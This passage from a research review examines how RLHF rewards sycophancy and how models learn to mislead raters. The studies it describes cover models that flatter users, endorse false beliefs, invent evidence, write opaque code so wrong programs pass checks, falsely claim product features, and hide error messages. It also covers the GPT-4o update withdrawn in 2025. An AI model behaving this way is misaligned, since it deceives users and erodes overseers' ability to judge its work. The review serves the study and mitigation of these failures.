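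Real raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting preferences on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, this guarantee requires $B$ to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a preference for agreement of about 56%.

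Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's misconception and pick the answer they believe is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that shared misconceptions do most harm when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as happens with thumbs-up buttons.

### Whether people reward agreement

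The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and then used the features to predict which answers raters preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. In the example of a model that starts at 30% agreement, this difference would raise the rate to 35% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 0.1.

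Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. This was a severe test, because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 drafts. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no access to the internet, also tended to pick the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

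Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' opinions of a text and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N to an earlier Claude model, it repeated fewer of users' mistakes. The covariance condition allows for this, since the correlation depends on which answers the starting model writes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

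Users are often right, so a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may simply be rewarding a correct answer. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Excluding ties, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between models, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

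Much of this preference, but not all, was for agreement with valid claims. The datasets differ widely in the cases that matter here, where the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the winning answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the loser more often than it was less agreeable, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. This seems right, but strong optimisation could still amplify a weak preference. They also note that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. They graded existing labels and did not train reward models on them, so they could not say how often this happens.

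People seem to reward agreement more clearly when their own conduct is in question. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who received replies that either endorsed or criticised their side of a quarrel. The quarrel was imaginary in two experiments, and in the third, participants discussed a real one with a chatbot. Those whose side was endorsed rated the replies 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to use the same source again.

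In the experiment with real quarrels, endorsement made participants feel more in the right by about 1 point on a 7-point scale and less willing to make amends by 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence.

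These are ratings of single replies, since each participant saw only one kind. There was no neutral condition, so the ratings show that endorsement was rated higher than criticism, but not that it would be rated higher than a tactful reply that took no side. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask outside raters to judge the replies, which would have been one way to test the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Still, the ratings make it easier to understand how a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025 became so flattering.

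### Reward gaps and their effect on behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, had learned to favour agreement. They used factual questions in which a user either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

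They then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Some match was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the experiment also shows that a gap measured on answers written on request predicts what happens to another model's ordinary answers. After PPO training, the second model was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts than before, although the measured gaps favoured correction on most of them.

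The share of 30% to 40% is uncertain. Answers written under instructions to support the user may also be warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for style. Some prompts also contain no misconception. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and guesses blue. All three reward models are also small by commercial standards.

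AI judges can create a similar gap without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite. They then compared how often the models endorsed claims they should have challenged. After 10 training steps, the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for the models trained on the values than for their counterparts. After 1,000 steps it was 3 points higher, at 39.9% against 36.9%, and it was higher for all 20 values.

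This is a direct observation of a bias growing during training, but not an estimate of how much sycophancy AI judges cause in practice, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce the effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went both ways.

### Sycophancy in current models

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on requests for personal advice. Their main result was that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could be read as a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. On 3,027 general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chart in *Science* labels each model with its difference from that baseline, on average 48%. The labels appear to be percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If they were relative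 increases, the models would be at only 58%. In either case, the rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, typically 885 per model, so most replies to these questions did neither.

In a second test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

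More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models about 3,300 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. On average, it was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user invited it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate of sycophancy by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic than they appear in tests without a profile, though a real product's memory is usually less complete than these profiles were.

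Developers' own reports tend to be less specific. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which apparently have the opposite fault.

### Penalising agreement

If the reward is too high for agreement, a developer can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

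$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

for prompts that contain a false belief, where $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement on a given prompt from rising above the reference model's rate is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the 30% example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{1/\beta}$, so a penalty of one point restores the rate to 30% for any β. In general, the penalty needed depends on β. In the example where one agreeing answer in ten was irresistible, it is 2.35 points at β = 1 and 3.44 points at β = 0.5.

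Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the reference model, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. The penalty reduces the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so the model keeps whatever else RLHF has taught it about which answers are better, both among those that agree and among those that don't. The penalty only stops agreement from rising above the reference model's level, so a reference model that endorses a false belief 30% of the time will go on doing so. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all false-belief prompts. This holds average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

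The hard part is building the detector. It has to recognise when the user is wrong, or the penalty will also apply to deserved agreement, and it has to recognise an endorsement even when the answer only hints at it or leaves out inconvenient facts. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched people's judgements on about 92% of examples, which is good for measurement but may not be enough for training. Suppose a detector catches 95% of agreeing answers in the 30% example, and the penalty is one point. At β = 1, the rate of agreement after training is 32%, barely above the original 30%. At β = 0.1, more than 99% of answers agree with the user in ways that the detector misses.

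In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward as a penalty. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and used best-of-N with up to 32 drafts. As N grew, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely with the original reward and less closely with the penalty.

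This supports the general idea, but a policy has far more chances to find answers that the probe misjudges during full reinforcement learning than in 32 drafts. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they left to future work how much the penalty reduces quality. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their version, so only their proof supports its main promise, that it reduces sycophancy with the least possible harm to everything else.

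## Answers that mislead evaluators, and ways to help evaluators check

A model can win approval by agreeing with the user only if the user has expressed an opinion. Even when the user hasn't, it can win approval for a wrong answer if the rater doesn't notice the mistake. Both are forms of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing the rater instead of helping them. Hidden mistakes are the harder problem for a developer, because even a rater who resists flattery and wants only the truth can miss them.

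### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, on tasks with an answer key. One model read long passages, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

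The training reward for the passage questions came either from a reward model trained on people's untimed judgements of similar arguments or from one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues first watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

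Wen and colleagues then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Correct verdicts earned more money. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question about a passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
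|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators were less accurate than chance after training. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

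The trained models had learned recognisable tactics. Before RLHF, the passage model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for option A and then concluding with option B. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own three to five tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The model's attempt at the same problem before RLHF passed 58%, but evaluators found the bug because the code was so clearly laid out.

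As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. The models then answered correctly more often, and people accepted far fewer of the remaining mistakes than after training on the flawed rewards.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe. Anthropic researchers had earlier used one to spot bad code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at separating good behaviour from bad, where chance is 50%. A similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF model, even after tuning. They conclude that deliberately planted deception is a poor test for detectors. A simpler explanation may be that the probe had nothing to find, because a small model that has learned to pass easy tests may not internally represent that its program is wrong,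 whereas a sleeper agent is trained to write bad code in response to a specific trigger.

### How much depends on the set-up

The time limits are easy to criticize. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need around fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators could do little more than skim them in three. Wen and colleagues took the limit from earlier experiments and point out that anonymous users who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute. They did not test whether more time would have closed the gap.

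Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). They found in the code that the reward model for the passage questions was never given the passage. The policy was given only the opening, which, according to GPT-4o, was not enough to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can improve its reward only by sounding more convincing. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

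They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

The missing passages can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or prompts had evidently removed part of the effect already, which makes the original result look fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the new model's remaining mistakes would have fooled people. They also did not retrain the programming model, whose training had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short and a limit on program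 length that may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues defended the flawed rewards as part of the design, since people in a hurry can't check a long passage either. That is a fair reason to use a reward model that can't check the passage, but not to use a policy that hasn't read it, because no developer would want to train a model to answer questions that way. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, and it shows that optimisation can mislead people when persuasion is the easiest way to a higher score. The rerun shows that giving correct answers can be easier with a better model and a fairer task. If so, the risk should be greatest on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and those tasks change as models improve.

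### Indifference to truth

Another set of experiments, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *RLHS*, used a simulated online shop where the chatbot could see every product's features and the customer could see at most the price. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to ask which ones had it. A larger language model played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one. As the chatbot was trained on these choices, satisfaction kept rising while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

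*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, examined these models more closely. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before RLHF and 68% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 21% to 85%.

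To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compared what the model claimed with what it seemed to believe. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, and $y$ is 1 if it tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says the opposite, their index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|.$$

Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that a product has a certain feature at 90% for half the products and 10% for the other half. If it claims the feature only for the first half, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 70% of the other half, the correlation drops to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.58. A chatbot that always claims the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by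 0.29. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the model's commitment to reporting the truth, more than a loss of its ability to recognize it.

They also found more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A paltering answer left the customer 0.49 points worse off before RLHF and 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures are less certain because an AI judge decided what counted as paltering, and people who labelled the same kinds of misleading language agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

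This is clear evidence that training can break the link between a model's beliefs and its statements to people, but the experimental setup made this easy to produce. The task was narrow, the models were small, a language model supplied all the training ratings, and the customer rated the conversation before finding out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues also tested commercial models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found more misleading language when they prompted the assistant to serve a company's interests alongside the user's. They had no pre-RLHF versions of these models, so they couldn't measure how much of the misleading language came from human feedback.

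### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with three minutes for a long passage, a student with four tests for a program and a customer who can't see a product's features all have to guess at what they can't check. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model RLHF in such situations in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The rater sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the average value of what might have happened. RLHF then favours whichever policy looks best to someone with those beliefs.

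This example is adapted from one of theirs. An assistant has to install some software, and an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user and not trying is worth 0. A failure is worth -4 if the user sees the error message and -6 if the assistant suppresses it, because the user will then run into the problem later. The rater reads a log that shows any success and any error the assistant didn't suppress. The log shows nothing if the assistant suppressed an error or never tried.

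Suppose a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try. The rater would then value the empty log at $0.1 \times (-6) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.6$, much higher than the −4 for an error message that reports the failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 3 | 3 |
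| Installs and hides any error | 2 | 4.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors scores 1.7 points higher than showing them, though it is worse for the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rater would prefer a failure with hidden errors to one with visible errors 97% of the time. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater believed that an empty log meant a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time.

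Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than the best policy would and raters overestimate it more. They distinguish it from overjustification, where the policy wastes effort on looking good. Suppose a second installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but by default the log records only errors, so it stays empty. The rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant did the work, and so judges the empty log to be worth 6. If the assistant prints pages of detail, the rater can see that it succeeded, but has to read through them, which lowers the value to 8. The detailed log doesn't deceive the rater, but RLHF will favour it because 8 beats 6, even though the quiet installation was worth 10. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what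 to do next.

They prove that if RLHF picks the wrong policy because of what raters can't see, at least one of these two things must have happened. The proof is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's results and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then for any policy

$$\text{average judgement} = \text{average quality} + E^+ - E^-.$$

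If the chosen policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, it must have a larger $E^+ - E^-$. Either its $E^+$ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is smaller, which is overjustification. In the installation example, hiding errors makes the rater overestimate half of the attempts by 5.4 points, which accounts for the whole difference between 2 and 4.7. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes unlimited comparison data, so more labels can't solve the problem.

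A developer who knew exactly what raters see and believe could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues did this in small simulations, and it produced the best policy in three out of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. But even then, the feedback may not contain enough information to determine what the rater values. In the example, the developer learns only that an empty log is worth −0.6 to the rater. A hidden failure worth −6 and no attempt worth 0 would explain that, but so would a hidden failure worth +3 and no attempt worth −1, since $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-1)$ is also −0.6. With the second pair of values, hiding errors would be right. Raters' beliefs also differ, and nobody has a complete list of them, so it is usually more practical to let raters see more.

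### More time, more people and more expertise

The simplest way to catch more errors is to ask several people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters recruited online checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and they could use the web. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Voting corrects individual slips but not the mistakes that most people make, and a policy would learn to exploit those.

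Extra time may not help people who don't know the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Some participants also had guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. The participants knew the model was usually right, which may have led them to look for evidence that supported the answers and stop when they found it.

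Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing a problem often didn't affect their own scores. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI judge was wrong and 17% where it was right.

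Careful ratings are also of little use if the reward model has no access to what the raters relied on. One of the reward models that Wen and colleagues used was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit, but training with it still produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts. According to Chandna and colleagues, those people had several aids for checking an argument, and the reward model had none of them.

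### AI assistants and critics

If people can't check everything themselves, another model could help by pointing out flaws or finding evidence. In the most encouraging results, from a DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, well above the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

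They then tried ten kinds of assistance for the people who were given the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and relevant quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This took overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people were getting about 85% of the difficult sentences right. But as raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of assistance that steered them more strongly made them worse.

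A larger experiment, with one of the same lead authors, was less successful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, such as spotting deception in a conversation or danger in an AI agent's plan. Without help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78%.

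In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. In a second form, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% where the model was wrong. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people had little to do except approve them.

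For RLHF, raters' ability to reject bad answers matters more than their overall accuracy. A policy generates many answers during training, and optimisation reinforces wrong ones that score well. If an AI assistant makes raters better at approving good answers but worse at rejecting bad ones, their average accuracy can rise while convincing mistakes earn more reward. This is most likely when the assistant is a copy of the policy or has learned from similar data, since it will tend to miss the same mistakes.

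Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for all the differences. The effects also varied widely by task. Both forms of assistance improved judgements about bias by more than 30 points, but the three-answer form lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points, perhaps partly because the assistant couldn't search the web. Rules for predicting whether to trust the person or the model didn't help on average. Across 260 combinations of methods and tasks, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below simply using whichever source was better. Models' confidence was a useful guide in DeepMind's fact-checking but was apparently too unreliable here.

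Critics, which look for faults in an answer instead of suggesting one, can also mislead evaluators. The best-known is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. Jain and colleagues summarise its results as mixed, since it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critic can raise false objections, and training on ratings from people who use a critic can teach the policy to make mistakes that the critic doesn't flag. The developer would have to keep retraining the critic on the policy's latest answers and use questions with known answers to keep measuring what evaluators miss even with the critic's help.

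The experiment by Shi and colleagues still gives a reason to keep people involved. The correlation between the mistakes of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so a second model is cheaper than a person but adds less new information.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an opponent can attack them. Whether this works with human judges has to be tested, and Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

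The usual comparison is with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is right half the time. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges agreed with such advisers more often as the models got stronger, which made the judges less accurate. This is a good argument for giving the adviser an opponent, but the test is unusually harsh on the adviser, because most real models are right more often than not and people know it.

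To get closer to that situation, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave them difficult questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the question with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments had no overall benefit, but it did make people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found with their assistants. A developer who mainly wants to catch convincing mistakes might accept some loss of accuracy on other questions in return.

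Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more optimistic experiment, in which people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the original gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

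Debate also fails if both sides share a misconception, because neither will raise the objection that matters. This is likely when the debaters are copies of one model. And if developers reward debaters for winning, the debaters have the same incentive as any other policy to say whatever persuades the judge. Some of this is easy to catch. A program that checks whether quotations appear in the passage would detect many of the fabrications in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, though it wouldn't detect real quotations taken out of context.

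### Ratings given in hindsight

A developer can wait to ask raters until they know whether an answer served them well, instead of helping them predict it. In the installation example, a rater who tries the software the next day will discover any hidden failure. Hiding errors then scores its true value of 2, which is lower than the 3 for honesty.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In the online shop, the simulated customer talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy, learns whether the product has the feature they needed, and only then gives a rating. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF, with either PPO or DPO.

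The method works because it takes the prediction out of the chatbot's reach. A rater who judges on the spot estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}\big[U(s)\big],$$

the average benefit $U$ over the states of the world $s$ that the rater believes possible. That belief $b$ depends on their state of mind $z$, and so on what the chatbot has just told them. Simulation replaces $b$ with the simulator's own distribution over states, which the chatbot's words can't affect if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by making customers too optimistic.

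Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped in the simulated store, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met their needs, and then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
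| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. Training on hindsight ratings also slightly improved results on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, although the chatbot was trained only in the shop setting.

In this study, a language model supplied the ratings used for training, and people only evaluated the chatbots. The shop is also an easy case, because its simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations won't capture long chains of cause and effect. Even with hindsight, people see only the results of the choice they made. Shoppers in the study who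 bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot could talk someone out of a good purchase without getting a lower rating for it.

Hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the rater, but the policy can still exploit any error in the simulator. For example, if the simulator always shows one brand of television lasting for years, the policy will learn to recommend that brand, whether or not the televisions last.

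## What happens when models are trained on users' own ratings

Companies usually have to collect ratings before they can learn how an answer turned out. The cheapest ratings come from users, who click a thumbs-up button for free when they read the answer, and a popular chatbot collects very large numbers of these clicks. But unlike most paid annotators, users rate answers to their own questions, often hope for a particular answer and follow no guidelines.

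Users also reveal a lot about themselves before they rate anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A conversation with a user gives it enough information to learn different tricks for different people. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as those behind HH-RLHF did, fall somewhere in between.)

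There is some evidence that having a stake in the answer affects how much raters favor agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 7.8 percentage points when the user's claim was low-stakes and 16.3 points when it was high-stakes. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were paid to play the part of users, the margin was 12.5 points for low-stakes claims and 2.9 for high-stakes ones. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

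### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

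A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and a reward learned from users' clicks scores it 3 points above. The flattering answer's combined score is 0.6 points lower with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.2 points higher with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the flattering answer rise from about 1:400 to about 7:1.

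OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

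The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, much the same evidence as the new reward used. If people like answers that serve them badly, training will reward those answers and the test will count them as successes.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking future releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the longer one, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction,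 without explaining how to measure it. It also promised more personalisation, which could work against the other changes, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that every model they tested became more sycophantic when given a user profile.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we don't know how much of the change came from those ratings.

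### Live training at Meta and Cursor

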